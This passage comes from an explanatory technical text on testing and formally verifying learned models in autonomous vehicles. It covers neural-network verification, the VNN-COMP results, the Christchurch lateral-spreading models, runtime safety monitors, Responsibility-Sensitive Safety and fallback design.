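Waymo's good crash record and the repeated fault are both real. If one illegal pass in a thousand injured a child, 20 passes would cause 0.02 injuries on average, far too few to affect Waymo's crash statistics. The cameras on the buses revealed the fault because they recorded every illegal pass, whether or not anyone was hurt. A company that tracks only crashes would probably learn of such a fault only after it had injured a child.

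The case also shows that a repair is hard to test. A car that stops for 20 staged buses in a row could still fail to stop for one in ten, and real buses differ in their lights, position and surrounding traffic.

### What testing leaves open

Testing can miss faults that depend on combinations of conditions, as well as rare events. If a scene has ten features, such as the weather, the time of day and the pedestrian's clothing, and each can take five values, there are 9.8 million combinations. At one test a minute, it would take over 18 years to try them all. Engineers can cover every pair of values with far fewer tests, but those tests could miss a fault that occurs only when three conditions coincide, such as a low sun, a wet road and a child in white.

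Conditions also change after the tests, such as when a city buys different buses or people start riding a new kind of scooter. Engineers cannot rely on their own sense of which scenes are difficult, either. Experts at the workshop that Kriston and colleagues describe concluded that the hardest cases for an automated car may be very different from those for a human driver. A test suite made up of scenes that people find hard may therefore miss easy-looking scenes that the network handles poorly.

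An explanation can suggest what to test next, as with the detector that relied on crossing stripes. If one suggests that a car stops for school buses because of the children on the pavement rather than the stop arm, the next test is a bus with its arm out and no children in sight. Kriston and colleagues suggest that explanations could also help verify that a car passed a difficult test because it recognised the situation rather than something artificial in the test setup.

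If an explanation used in this way is wrong, the engineers waste only one test. They can also form hypotheses without an explanation method. Utesch and colleagues propose borrowing from experimental psychology, in which researchers guess at a hidden process, predict how it will respond to a new situation, and revise the guess if the prediction fails. Removing the traffic cone on the CW-Net test course was an experiment of this kind.

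Using an explanation to decide which tests to skip is much riskier. If only three of the ten features affected braking, 125 combinations would cover them, and the engineers could run every one in about two hours. But if the explanation had missed a fourth feature, they would have skipped the tests that could reveal the mistake. They can guard against this by varying the other seven features at random while they run the 125 combinations.

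## What does formal verification of a learned model prove?

Formal verification can cover every input in a stated range because it works from the model's arithmetic instead of a sample of examples. It can end with a proof that the model meets its specification throughout the range, with a counterexample (an input for which the specification fails), or with no answer because the verifier ran out of time. The verifier needs every number in the model, but engineers don't need to understand what those numbers mean, so they can prove properties of an opaque model.

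### A braking network with two units

Many neural networks consist mainly of ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. This braking network has two:

y = ReLU(s − d) − ReLU(s − 0.5) − 0.1

Here s is the speed at which the car approaches a stationary obstacle, in units of 100 km/h, and d is the distance to the obstacle, in units of 100 metres. The car brakes if y is above 0. The specification requires the car to brake whenever s is between 0.5 and 1 and d is between 0 and 0.2, which means whenever it is travelling at 50 to 100 km/h and the obstacle is no more than 20 metres ahead.

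A satisfiability solver looks for an input that breaks the specification, which here means values of s and d in those ranges that make y zero or less. Each ReLU is either on or off, so there are four cases, and in each case y is a simple linear formula. Since s is at least 0.5 and d is at most 0.2, neither s − d nor s − 0.5 can be negative. That leaves only the case where both units are on:

y = (s − d) − (s − 0.5) − 0.1 = 0.4 − d

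For y to be zero or less, d would have to be at least 0.4, which is outside the range. This proves that the network meets the specification for every input.

The number of cases doubles with every ReLU. A network with 300 of them has 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰, so a solver has to rule out huge groups of cases at once. When one combination of active and inactive units leads to a contradiction, some solvers record the reason and skip every other combination to which it applies.

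Bound propagation avoids listing cases by calculating the range of values that each unit can produce. With interval bounds, the simplest version, s − d lies between 0.3 and 1, and s − 0.5 lies between 0 and 0.5. The lowest possible y is then 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.1 = −0.3, and the highest is 1 − 0 − 0.1 = 0.9. This range includes both braking and not braking, so it doesn't prove that the car always brakes. The range is too wide because the calculation combines a speed of 0.5 in one unit with a speed of 1 in the other, although the car has only one speed. A better version carries formulas through the network instead of numbers. The shared s then cancels, which gives y = 0.4 − d again. This is at least 0.2, so the car always brakes.

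In larger networks, many ReLUs could be either on or off within the range. The verifier then encloses each of these between two straight lines, which loses some precision. If the final bound is too loose to settle the question, branch-and-bound splits the problem into smaller ones. In the braking network, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound on y of 0.2 minus the width of the speed range. The full range is 0.5 wide, which gives −0.3, and each half gives −0.05. Both are inconclusive, but each quarter gives 0.075. The four quarters cover the whole range, so the specification holds. Images have too many pixel values to split this way, so verifiers for image networks usually split on whether a particular ReLU is on or off.

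If the specification also covers obstacles up to 50 metres away, the model doesn't satisfy it. At s = d = 0.5, both units output zero and y is −0.1, so the car doesn't brake. Anyone can check this counterexample by putting these values of s and d into the formula.

### Checking an earthquake model

Decision trees are also easy to encode for a solver, because a tree is already a set of if-then-else statements. Kumar used this to check models that predict lateral spreading, in which an earthquake makes wet ground slide sideways towards a river bank or other drop, known as a free face. The models learned from 7,291 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand, after the 2011 earthquake, and 42% of the sites had spread. Their inputs are the depth of the groundwater, the distance to the nearest free face, the slope of the ground and the strength of the shaking, measured in units of gravity (g). Kumar wrote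 four specifications, with limits chosen for Christchurch:

- Groundwater: if groundwater is more than 5 metres deep, the model must not predict spreading.
- Shaking: stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk.
- Distance: more than 2.5 km from a free face, with shaking below 0.35 g, the model must not predict spreading.
- Flat ground: the distance rule must hold at least where the slope is under 0.1%.

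To see how the solver finds a violation, suppose a model adds the outputs of two trees and predicts spreading if the total is above zero. For groundwater deeper than 5 metres, one tree gives 0.05 when shaking is at least 0.42 g. The other gives 0.2 within 1 km of a free face. A site with groundwater at 5.5 metres, shaking of 0.45 g and a free face 0.5 km away gets a total of 0.25, so the model predicts spreading, which breaks the groundwater rule. Kumar's main XGBoost model has 100 trees with 2,380 end points in total, and the solver found a violation of each rule within a second.

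| Model | Accuracy | Groundwater | Shaking | Distance | Flat ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | 82.5% | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| EBM, unconstrained | 80.1% | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| EBM, shaking constrained | 70.5% | Broken | Proved | Broken | Broken |
| XGBoost, three inputs constrained | 69.3% | Broken | Proved | Broken | Broken |
| EBM, all inputs constrained | 67.2% | Broken | Proved | Proved | Proved |

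The unconstrained EBM, an interpretable model, broke all four rules, just as the opaque XGBoost model did. Its interpretability would have helped an engineer find only some of these violations. The graph for shaking has a visible dip, so an engineer could have found that violation without a solver. The groundwater violation is harder to see because it comes from adding terms together. At a site 5 metres from a free face, the other terms outweighed the effect of deep groundwater, and the model predicted spreading with 84% probability. To rule out such cases by eye, an engineer would have to add up four graphs and six surfaces for every combination of inputs.

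The EBM is easier for a person to read than XGBoost, but it was also slower to verify. The solver took 1,331 seconds to find a violation of the distance rule in the EBM and 0.19 seconds in XGBoost, because the EBM's detailed graphs and surfaces turn into a much larger formula.

SHAP did not clearly signal the problem either. In one of these violations, XGBoost predicted spreading with 91% probability at a site with groundwater 5.65 metres deep. SHAP ranked groundwater, the responsible feature, last at −0.12, behind distance (+1.67), shaking (+0.61) and slope (+0.52). The groundwater value may well be accurate, since the model's fault is that it gives deep groundwater too little weight. But an engineer would recognise the low value as a fault only with the groundwater rule already in mind.

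Kumar tried to repair the models with monotone constraints, which force an input to push the prediction in one direction only. With these constraints, the models obeyed the shaking rule. To prove this for XGBoost, the solver checked each tree separately, because if stronger shaking never lowers the output of any tree, it can't lower the sum. The 100 checks took 0.6 seconds, compared with 480 seconds for checking the whole model at once. But constraining the direction of an input's effect does not set a limit on the prediction, and even the fully constrained EBM gave a probability of 50.3% at a site with groundwater 5.003 metres deep. Kumar suggests that a rule that overrides the model's output might be a better remedy.

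Kumar trained 33 variants to measure how much accuracy a model loses by complying with the rules. The unconstrained variants were 74% to 84% accurate and the constrained ones 67% to 71%. The comparison covered only the shaking rule, on 120 sampled site profiles, and no variant with more than 80% accuracy fully complied with it. This rules out the most accurate variants, but Kumar checked all four rules only on the five models in the table and did not show that any model meets all four.

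The lost accuracy may matter less than it seems. All the data come from one earthquake, and none of the four inputs describes the soil, so the unconstrained models may have used the level of shaking to identify areas with weak soil. Such a pattern could improve test results but be dangerous elsewhere, like the asthma rule in the pneumonia data.

A counterexample also doesn't show how often a rule fails or how badly. Kumar tested XGBoost on a grid of 1.6 billion points without finding a violation of the distance rule. The violation the solver found lies in a strip 5 metres wide, on almost flat ground, where the predicted probability is only 54%. Few real sites would fall in it. The groundwater fault is more worrying, because XGBoost still broke the rule when Kumar set the limit at each of six other depths between 3 and 6 metres.

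### How large a network verifiers can handle

Verifiers for neural networks have improved greatly in the past decade. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual contest between them. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch-and-bound and runs on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108. A deliberately basic entry, which searches for counterexamples and then propagates bounds without branching, solved 1,551.

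ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision, shows how much faster verification has become. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs. When researchers first checked ten properties of these networks in 2017, the checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within a time limit of just under two minutes each.

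These are the winner's results on ACAS Xu and four sets of image problems:

| Network | Input values | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16, photo classification | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small YOLO, object detection | 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

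VGG16 is hard to verify because it has 138 million parameters, over 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, but they are also hard to verify because their arithmetic is more complicated than that of a ReLU network. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. Those proofs are hard to confirm because the problem set leaves out most cases with known counterexamples, which would help catch a tool that reports false proofs. The organisers marked ten of ACT's answers to other problems as incorrect.

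For the image problems in the table, the verifier starts from one image, lets chosen pixels change by up to a set amount, and tries to prove that the answer stays the same. For the transformers, the amount is 1/255 of the brightness range, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. For the YOLO detector, the specification is that at least one box still identifies the same object. This can be met even if the detector also draws boxes where there is no object, so a proof would not rule out phantom braking.

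The traffic-sign networks show the risk of relying on test accuracy. The best of them classified 96% of German test signs correctly, but the winning tool found small pixel changes that altered the classification in 36 of 45 problems. No tool proved that the classification was stable in any of the 45.

Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, usually at some loss of accuracy. One such network classified 83.5% of a set of small photographs correctly, and the verifier α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to 2/255. For a version trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Neither network is interpretable, so the trade-off is between accuracy and provability.

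Verifiers can be wrong. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. Ladner and colleagues recorded incorrect or unsupported answers from eight of the 13 tools, including one from the winner. Their long-term aim is to require proofs that others can check. Rounding can also undermine a proof, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while computers round their results. If a proof shows only that y is at least 0.0000001, the computer in the car might still calculate a value below zero. The two-unit network's margin of 0.2 is large enough that rounding would not push y below zero.

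### Why nobody can specify a pedestrian in pixels

A proof about small pixel changes doesn't need a definition of a pedestrian, because a person has already labelled the original image. But it covers only images almost identical to that one. In another set of VNN-COMP problems, the camera moves, but only by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. By comparison, a car travelling at 50 km/h with a camera that takes ten images a second moves 1.4 metres between images.

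An engineer would like to prove that the detector finds every pedestrian in every image from the operational design domain. The range of inputs was easy to write down for the two-unit network, but no formula exists for the set of images that contain a pedestrian. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, describe the same problem with the condition that a road bends strongly to the right. They found that if a verifier instead checks every possible combination of pixel values, it produces counterexamples that look unlike anything a camera would record, and experts reject them.

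Engineers can replace a requirement to identify pedestrians with one they can measure. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) start from a requirement to identify pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres ahead. They turn it into a requirement that no box the detector draws is more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. Engineers can test this on labelled images, but they can't prove it for all images, because a person has to say where each pedestrian is. The requirement is also incomplete, because a detector that drew no boxes would satisfy it. Hawkins and colleagues include a separate step to validate such requirements against the safety needs of the whole system.

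Even an exact specification can be wrong, as the two-unit network shows. The counterexample at s = d = 0.5 is a car travelling at 50 km/h with an obstacle 50 metres ahead. With half a second of delay, the car needs only 19 metres to stop, so it does not need to brake yet and the fault is in the specification. At 100 km/h the car needs 62 metres to stop, so the network is at fault when it fails to brake 50 metres from the obstacle. Between 50 and 100 km/h, this network does not brake until the obstacle is less than 40 metres away, and at 100 km/h the car would hit it at about 68 km/h. The original proof that the car always brakes within 20 metres of an obstacle remains correct.

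### Proofs that do not start from pixels

Cheng and colleagues supply the missing definition with a second network, which learns from labelled images to recognise a right-hand bend from the activity in one of the driving network's last layers. The verifier examines only the layers after that one, looking for activity that the second network classes as a right-hand bend but that makes the driving network steer left. To exclude activity that no real image would cause, it searches only values within the range recorded on the training images. A monitor in the car therefore has to check that the activity caused by each new image stays within this range.

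They tried the method on an Audi network that chooses the next point for a car to steer towards, using data from a stretch of German motorway. Under these assumptions, they proved that when the road bends right, the network never suggests steering far to the left, but they could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on. Separate ranges for each unit were often too loose, like the interval bounds in the two-unit network, so they sometimes also recorded the differences between neighbouring units.

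The method works only if the last layers contain the information that the definition needs. For vehicles in the next lane, the second network did little better than chance, probably because the driving network had discarded details that did not affect its output. Mistakes by the second network also leave gaps in the proof. If one image in ten shows a right-hand bend and the second network misses 2% of those, the proof leaves out 0.2% of all images.

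In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) leave the perception network out of the proof. They point out that a lane is hard to define in pixels, while the safety requirement on a lane-keeping car is fairly obvious. In their example, the car must stay within 2 metres of the lane's centre. They replace the network with a perception abstraction, a simple formula that gives a set of possible readings for each true position of the car. They make each set as large as they can while still proving that the car stays in its lane whichever reading it receives.

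The same idea works for braking at 50 km/h, where the car needs 19 metres to stop. If its distance readings are never wrong by more than 3 metres, a controller that brakes as soon as the reading falls to 22 metres will always stop in time. Engineers can prove this without defining what a pedestrian looks like, but they still have to establish the 3-metre limit for the real network.

Hsieh and colleagues measured how often their real network's readings fell within the proven sets, instead of proving they always would. In simulation, over 90% did under some conditions, but the match was poor under others. They warn against treating this percentage as the probability that the car is safe, because the simulation may not include each condition as often as it occurs on the road. One reading outside the set doesn't necessarily cause a crash, but at ten images a second, a 90% match would mean about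 one such reading every second. The abstraction is also a kind of explanation, since people can read the formula and see where the network's readings tend to be too high or too low.

Another approach uses a network to generate the images. In one set of VNN-COMP problems, one network draws a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead, and a second network estimates that distance from the picture. The only inputs are the distance and four numbers that control the rest of the scene, so a verifier can cover a continuous range of distances. The winning verifier proved 8 of the 21 specifications and found counterexamples to 12. These results apply only to pictures that the first network can draw, which may leave out much of what a real camera captures.

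### When the world differs from the proof

A proof about a moving car needs a model of how the car moves and what its sensors detect. Earlier researchers had proved that neural-network controllers could steer a one-tenth-scale racing car safely through a simulated track, using a laser scanner that measured the distance to the walls. On a real track, metallic surfaces deflected some of the laser beams, so the scanner registered gaps in the walls. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey and colleagues, 2023) reports that, of four of the verified controllers, two completed 90% of their real runs safely, one completed 80%, and one crashed every time. Covering the reflective surfaces greatly reduced crashes.

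Waite and colleagues responded by adding the deflected beams to the model. They used 115 real runs to train a network that predicts which beams will be deflected, and trained another network to repair the scans. They then proved that, with the repaired scans, one of the controllers would take a right-hand turn safely from a small range of starting positions.

The new proof is more relevant to the real track, but it depends on how well the noise network imitates real reflections. Some evidence suggests that the simulated noise was too mild. When Waite and colleagues simulated the original controllers with this noise and without repairing the scans, all four did better than they had on the real track. The one that had always crashed there completed 29% of its simulated runs safely. They left testing the repaired system on a real car for future work.

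### Guarantees about probability

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that existing methods cannot give provable guarantees for learned components in open surroundings such as city streets. They say that specifications are missing, networks are too large to verify, and failures are so easy to find that no one can expect a perfect model. Their point about size is now weaker. They wrote that verifiers could handle either small networks or changes to a few inputs, but some of the VGG16 proofs cover changes to every pixel value in a large network. The missing specifications are still a problem, and the traffic-sign results support their point about failures.

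They propose to prove statistical guarantees instead, by putting a limit on the probability that the model fails each time the system uses it:

G = Σ O(x) × e(x)

G, the probability that the model makes an error in use, is the sum of O(x)e(x) over all inputs, where O(x) is the probability that input x occurs in use and e(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. A pedestrian detector can meet a limit on G even if it makes some mistakes. Engineers would also analyse the whole system to find out how the detector's errors affect the car. Some verifiers already offer probabilistic results for networks too large for an exact proof.

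Distribution shift can break this guarantee too. If a detector is worse at night, G rises when the manufacturer sells the car in a place with more night driving.

Evidence for such a limit has to come from a sample. By the same arithmetic as for test miles, showing a limit of one failure in 10,000 scenes takes about 30,000 independent scenes without a failure. Engineers have to sample those scenes in the proportions the car will meet on the road, and a person or a better sensor has to establish the right answer for each one.

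## Can a proven safety monitor make an opaque model safe?

Engineers can put a small, readable program, called a runtime monitor, between an opaque model and a car's controls. The model proposes an action, such as accelerating. The monitor checks the proposal against a safety rule and, if the proposal breaks the rule, replaces it with a fallback action, such as braking. Engineers then have to prove only that the rule and the fallback keep the car safe whatever the model proposes, rather than that the model always acts safely.

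*Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, describes a general form of this design called Simplex. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, runs alongside a simpler one that engineers have checked thoroughly. The engineers work out the states from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe, and the system switches to that controller when it reaches the edge of that set. The Boeing 777, for example, has a complex main controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The checked part has to be small because proving software correct takes a lot of work. The seL4 operating-system kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, and proving it correct took about 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years.

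### A rule for a stationary obstacle

Suppose the monitor checks the car's speed v and its distance from a stationary obstacle every T seconds. The car can accelerate at up to A and brake at b or harder. If the monitor allows it to accelerate, then by the next check it may have travelled vT + AT²/2 and reached a speed of v + AT. It must still have room to stop from that speed, so the monitor allows acceleration only if

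gap > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b)

At 14 m/s (about 50 km/h), with T = 0.1 seconds, A = 2 m/s² and b = 8 m/s², the three terms are 1.4, 0.01 and 12.6 metres, so the gap must be more than about 14 metres.

A proof by induction shows that a car obeying this rule never hits the obstacle. The car counts as safe if the gap is larger than v²/(2b), the distance it needs to stop if it brakes immediately. A parked car with any gap is safe, because its stopping distance is zero. The remaining step is to show that a car that is safe at one check is still safe at the next.

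If the monitor allows acceleration, the car travels at most vT + AT²/2 before the next check. Subtracting this from both sides of the rule leaves a gap larger than (v + AT)²/(2b), which is the stopping distance at the new speed, so the car is still safe. If the monitor makes the car brake, every metre it travels shortens the gap by exactly a metre and the remaining stopping distance by at least a metre, so the gap stays larger than the stopping distance. The same argument applies at every later check, however long the journey.

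For example, the monitor lets a car 14.5 metres from the obstacle accelerate for one cycle. The car is then 13.1 metres away, travelling at 14.2 m/s, with a stopping distance of 12.6 metres. The monitor now makes it brake, and it stops half a metre from the obstacle. The proof doesn't depend on how the model chose to accelerate, so it holds however opaque the model is.

The rule assumes that the brakes work instantly. If they take half a second to engage, T has to be 0.6 seconds, and the minimum gap grows to 23 metres.

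### A proof for moving traffic

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) proves a similar rule for a car that shares a straight lane with another moving car. KeYmaera X is a program that checks proofs about systems combining computer decisions with continuous motion. The other car can accelerate or brake at any moment, within physical limits. The controlled car reacts at least once every T seconds, not necessarily at regular intervals, and can always brake with at least a certain force. Neither car reverses or exceeds a maximum speed.

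When the controlled car is behind, the rule compares where the two cars would stop if the one in front braked as hard as possible. If the front car is stationary, the condition for accelerating reduces to the rule above, plus an allowance for the length of the cars. When the controlled car is in front, the fallback is to accelerate away. Prebet and colleagues proved by induction that the cars never collide over unlimited time, whereas many other methods cover only a fixed number of seconds.

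They then used the proven rule in three ways:

- Monitoring checks the network's chosen action while the car is driving and replaces it with the fallback if it breaks the rule.
- Shielding also works during driving, but it uses the network's ranking of all the possible actions. If the network's first choice is to accelerate and its second is to hold its speed, the shield tries holding speed before it resorts to braking.
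- Advance verification searches for any safe state in which the network would choose an action that breaks the rule. If there is none, the car can drive without a monitor. This requires access to the network's numbers and far more computation, using the kind of verifier that proves properties of networks.

Prebet and colleagues trained two small networks to choose between braking, holding speed and accelerating in a highway simulator. The first trained in ordinary simulated traffic, where the car in front rarely brakes hard. For the second, they made the other cars start an emergency stop with a probability of 15% in each control cycle. Neither network passed advance verification. The verifier returned thousands of regions of unsafe choices, and the researchers ran simulations from examples in those regions:

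| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Regions with unsafe choices | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found in ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found when the car in front braked hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |
| Crashes in 1,000 sampled runs with hard braking in front | 996 | 0 |

The crashes in the middle two rows come from a deliberate search, so they are not crash rates. They also don't show that the second network was worse, because its verification covered scenes with up to five cars and the first network's covered only two. But the second network's results do show that sampled testing can miss many crashes. It drove 1,000 sampled runs without a crash, yet the researchers used the verifier to find thousands of situations in which it would crash.

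Without the monitor or the shield, the first network crashed 996 times, always in runs that started from states in which a crash was avoidable. Adding either one prevented all the crashes, although it made the network no easier to understand. The average driving score also rose from 5.4 to 16.5, close to the 17.6 that the network achieved by itself in ordinary traffic.

### When the simulator and the specification disagree

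Prebet and colleagues found that the simulator did not match the written specification of the problem. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. With the simulator's default settings, "brake" lowers the car's target speed by 5 m/s, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would accelerate to 15 m/s. A proof based on the specification would not have applied to that car, so the researchers changed the settings and trained new networks.

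In 221 of the second network's simulated crashes, the car would have crashed even if it had made an emergency stop, which seemed to contradict the proof that braking is enough. These crashes occurred because the simulator calculates motion in short time steps instead of continuously. If it moves a car at its old speed for a tenth of a second before updating the speed, a car braking from 14 m/s stops about 0.7 metres too far along. Shorter steps eliminated these false crashes, but almost all the crashes that the network itself caused remained.

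The simulator also sometimes produced speeds outside the limits in the proof. The shield would have switched itself off in those cases, so the researchers widened its limits. This was reasonable for an experiment, but on a real road it would mean relying on the shield in conditions the proof does not cover. Prebet and colleagues acknowledge that when the simulator and a model disagree, the error can be in the model. In *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022), Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues rate formal models as less realistic than simulation or road tests.

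### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known industrial version of such a rule is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems. RSS, set out in their 2017 paper *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, expresses five common-sense rules mathematically: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

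RSS does not promise that a car will never be in a crash, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it. It aims to ensure that the car never causes one. For a car following another, the minimum gap is

vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

The first three terms are the same as for a stationary obstacle. The last is the distance the front car travels while stopping, where u is its speed and B is the hardest it can brake. *Slow Down, Move Over (2023)* used KeYmaera X to prove that the RSS rules for distance along a lane prevent collisions.

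The result depends heavily on B. Using the earlier values, if both cars are travelling at 14 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², the rule requires a gap of only 1.8 metres. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead, the required gap is 4.2 metres, and a car that left only 1.8 metres could hit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise that a very large B covers almost every possible car but forces the car behind to treat all traffic as if it were standing still. They want regulators to set the values, which would make the acceptable level of caution a public decision.

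Koopman, Osyk and Weast examined these assumptions in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), a study supported by Intel, which then owned Mobileye. They found that the original formula compares only where the cars stop. If the car behind has much better brakes, it can hit the front car while both are still slowing down, even though its calculated stopping point is further back. The original proof avoids this by assuming that the car behind has weaker brakes. Koopman and colleagues added a formula that covers this case.

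Road conditions are a bigger problem. Ice, a slope, a bend or worn tyres can all reduce braking, and the two cars may have different grip even on the same stretch of road. Koopman and colleagues calculated the safe gap for two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a half-second response. It ranged from 1.4 metres, when the rear car had far better brakes, to 727 metres, when the rear car was on ice and the front car could stop extremely hard. A rule that always assumed the worst case would be safe, but it would require impractically large gaps on dry roads.

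They propose dividing the operational design domain into small sets of conditions, such as flat dry roads or icy hills, and proving a safe gap for each. The proof for dry roads holds only if the car correctly judges that the road is dry. That judgement is still uncertain, but engineers can test it separately from the braking rule.

Hidden pedestrians cause a similar difficulty, because the induction assumes that the car is safe when the obstacle first appears. If a child steps out 5 metres ahead of a car travelling at 14 m/s, the car needs over 12 metres to stop, and no monitor can prevent the collision. To stop within 5 metres, the car would have to pass parked vehicles at no more than about 29 km/h, even if its brakes responded instantly. Koopman and colleagues point out that traffic would come to a standstill if cars treated every parked vehicle as if it hid a child, so someone has to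 decide how much of this risk is acceptable.

The idea of responsibility is also less precise than the formula. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark (2018)* shows that two cars receiving information with different delays may disagree about when a situation became dangerous, and therefore about when each should have started to respond.

Mobileye describes RSS as a verifiable model. The rule itself is verifiable, but Chow and colleagues argue that a complete RSS system is not, because it gets its distances and speeds from the car's full perception system.

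### What the monitor can see

A monitor that receives a gap of 50 metres when the real gap is 10 will allow the car to accelerate into the obstacle. If a neural network supplies the distance, the proof depends on a network that nobody has verified. One response is to add a margin for errors in the distance readings, as in the earlier braking example with a 3-metre limit. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving (2021)* describes another, an extension of RSS for uncertain perception. Suppose the perception system is 99.9% confident that the true scene is one of several possibilities, and an action is safe in all of them. The action is then safe with at least 99.9% probability, provided the stated confidence is accurate.

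In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) remove the network from the safety layer. They reviewed four fatal crashes with public investigation reports, and in each the driving system had failed to detect an obstacle or had ignored it. One system ignored a pedestrian after its classification of the pedestrian changed. They argue that a car can avoid an obstacle without identifying it. Their safety layer uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and a conventional geometric algorithm that groups the reflections into objects. The layer only has to establish that something solid is in the way, so it doesn't need a definition of a pedestrian in pixels.

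The algorithm is simple enough for Bansal and colleagues to calculate how tall an object must be for the car to detect it at a given distance. That distance limits the car's speed. If the lidar is certain to detect an obstacle at 40 metres, the stationary-obstacle rule gives a top speed of about 88 km/h with the earlier braking values. They tested the design in simulation by making the main detector miss obstacles. The guarantee holds only under stated conditions, including that data always arrive on time and intact.

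Chow and colleagues instead want a monitor that is simple enough to verify, prevents collisions in a wide range of ordinary conditions, and intervenes only when necessary. They argue that no conventional monitor can do all three. A simple lidar monitor that reacts to every small group of reflections will brake for snow, while one that ignores them may let the vehicle hit a motorcycle. Filtering out the snow correctly takes complicated software.

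In this design, the main system does the filtering and must then give the monitor evidence that the road is clear. It selects lidar points whose beams passed through the space ahead without hitting anything nearby, and the monitor checks that these points are far enough away and close enough together to rule out an obstacle. The lidar unit digitally signs its data, so the main system cannot fabricate points. Checking the evidence is much easier than finding it. The monitor took 82 lines of code, while the part that selects the points took 2,231.

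Researchers tested the monitor on a one-tenth-scale car. With confetti as snow, the monitor accepted the evidence that the path was clear. In another test, they used thin plastic cables as fallen branches and made the main system mistake them for snow. The points the system left out created a hole in the evidence, and the monitor stopped the car. The test was small, and what the monitor can detect depends on its settings. One setting could rule out objects at least 90 cm wide at 96 metres, which is enough to detect a car but not a motorcycle. Thin horizontal barriers can also fall between the lidar's scan lines.

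### Unnecessary braking

The proofs show that the monitor brakes whenever it needs to, but they do not rule out unnecessary braking. Chow and colleagues' monitor cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. If the car stops for the bag and another car runs into it, the other driver would be responsible under RSS, but people could still be injured.

Adding sensors does not remove this trade-off. Suppose a car has three sensors, each of which misses one obstacle in 100 and falsely detects one every 10,000 km, and their errors are independent. If the car brakes whenever any sensor detects an obstacle, it misses one obstacle in a million but brakes unnecessarily three times every 10,000 km. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* reports the same threefold increase. If the car brakes only when at least two sensors detect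 an obstacle, unnecessary braking becomes very rare, but the car misses about 300 obstacles in a million. Real sensors can fail together, for example in fog, so misses are more common than in this calculation.

*Ensuring Safe Autonomy (2024)* notes that worst-case assumptions make automated vehicles perform systematically worse than they could. Even when the car doesn't brake suddenly, leaving very large gaps invites other drivers to cut in, and each of them shortens the gap again. Engineers therefore need to measure how often a monitor intervenes and how often those interventions are correct, as they would for any other braking system.

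### When there is no safe fallback

Braking is a good fallback for a car approaching an obstacle, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway or on a level crossing may cause a crash. Steiner argues in *Safety Architectures for Self-Driving Cars* that self-driving cars must be fail-operational, meaning that they keep working after a fault instead of switching off. The fallback must then be able to drive at least as far as a safe place to stop, so it needs more perception and there is more code to verify. According to Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023) in *The Safety Shell*, no widely accepted design yet keeps a driverless car available as much as possible while also ensuring its safety in complex conditions.

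In medicine there may be no safe action. For a patient on a ventilator, both removing the breathing tube and leaving it in can do harm. A monitor could enforce simple limits, such as never recommending removal when the patient's oxygen level is too low. But within those limits, it could override a wrong recommendation only if it had a better way of deciding, and the hospital could then use that method instead of the model. For such tasks, engineers have to rely on evidence about the model itself.

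### Understanding the monitor instead of the model

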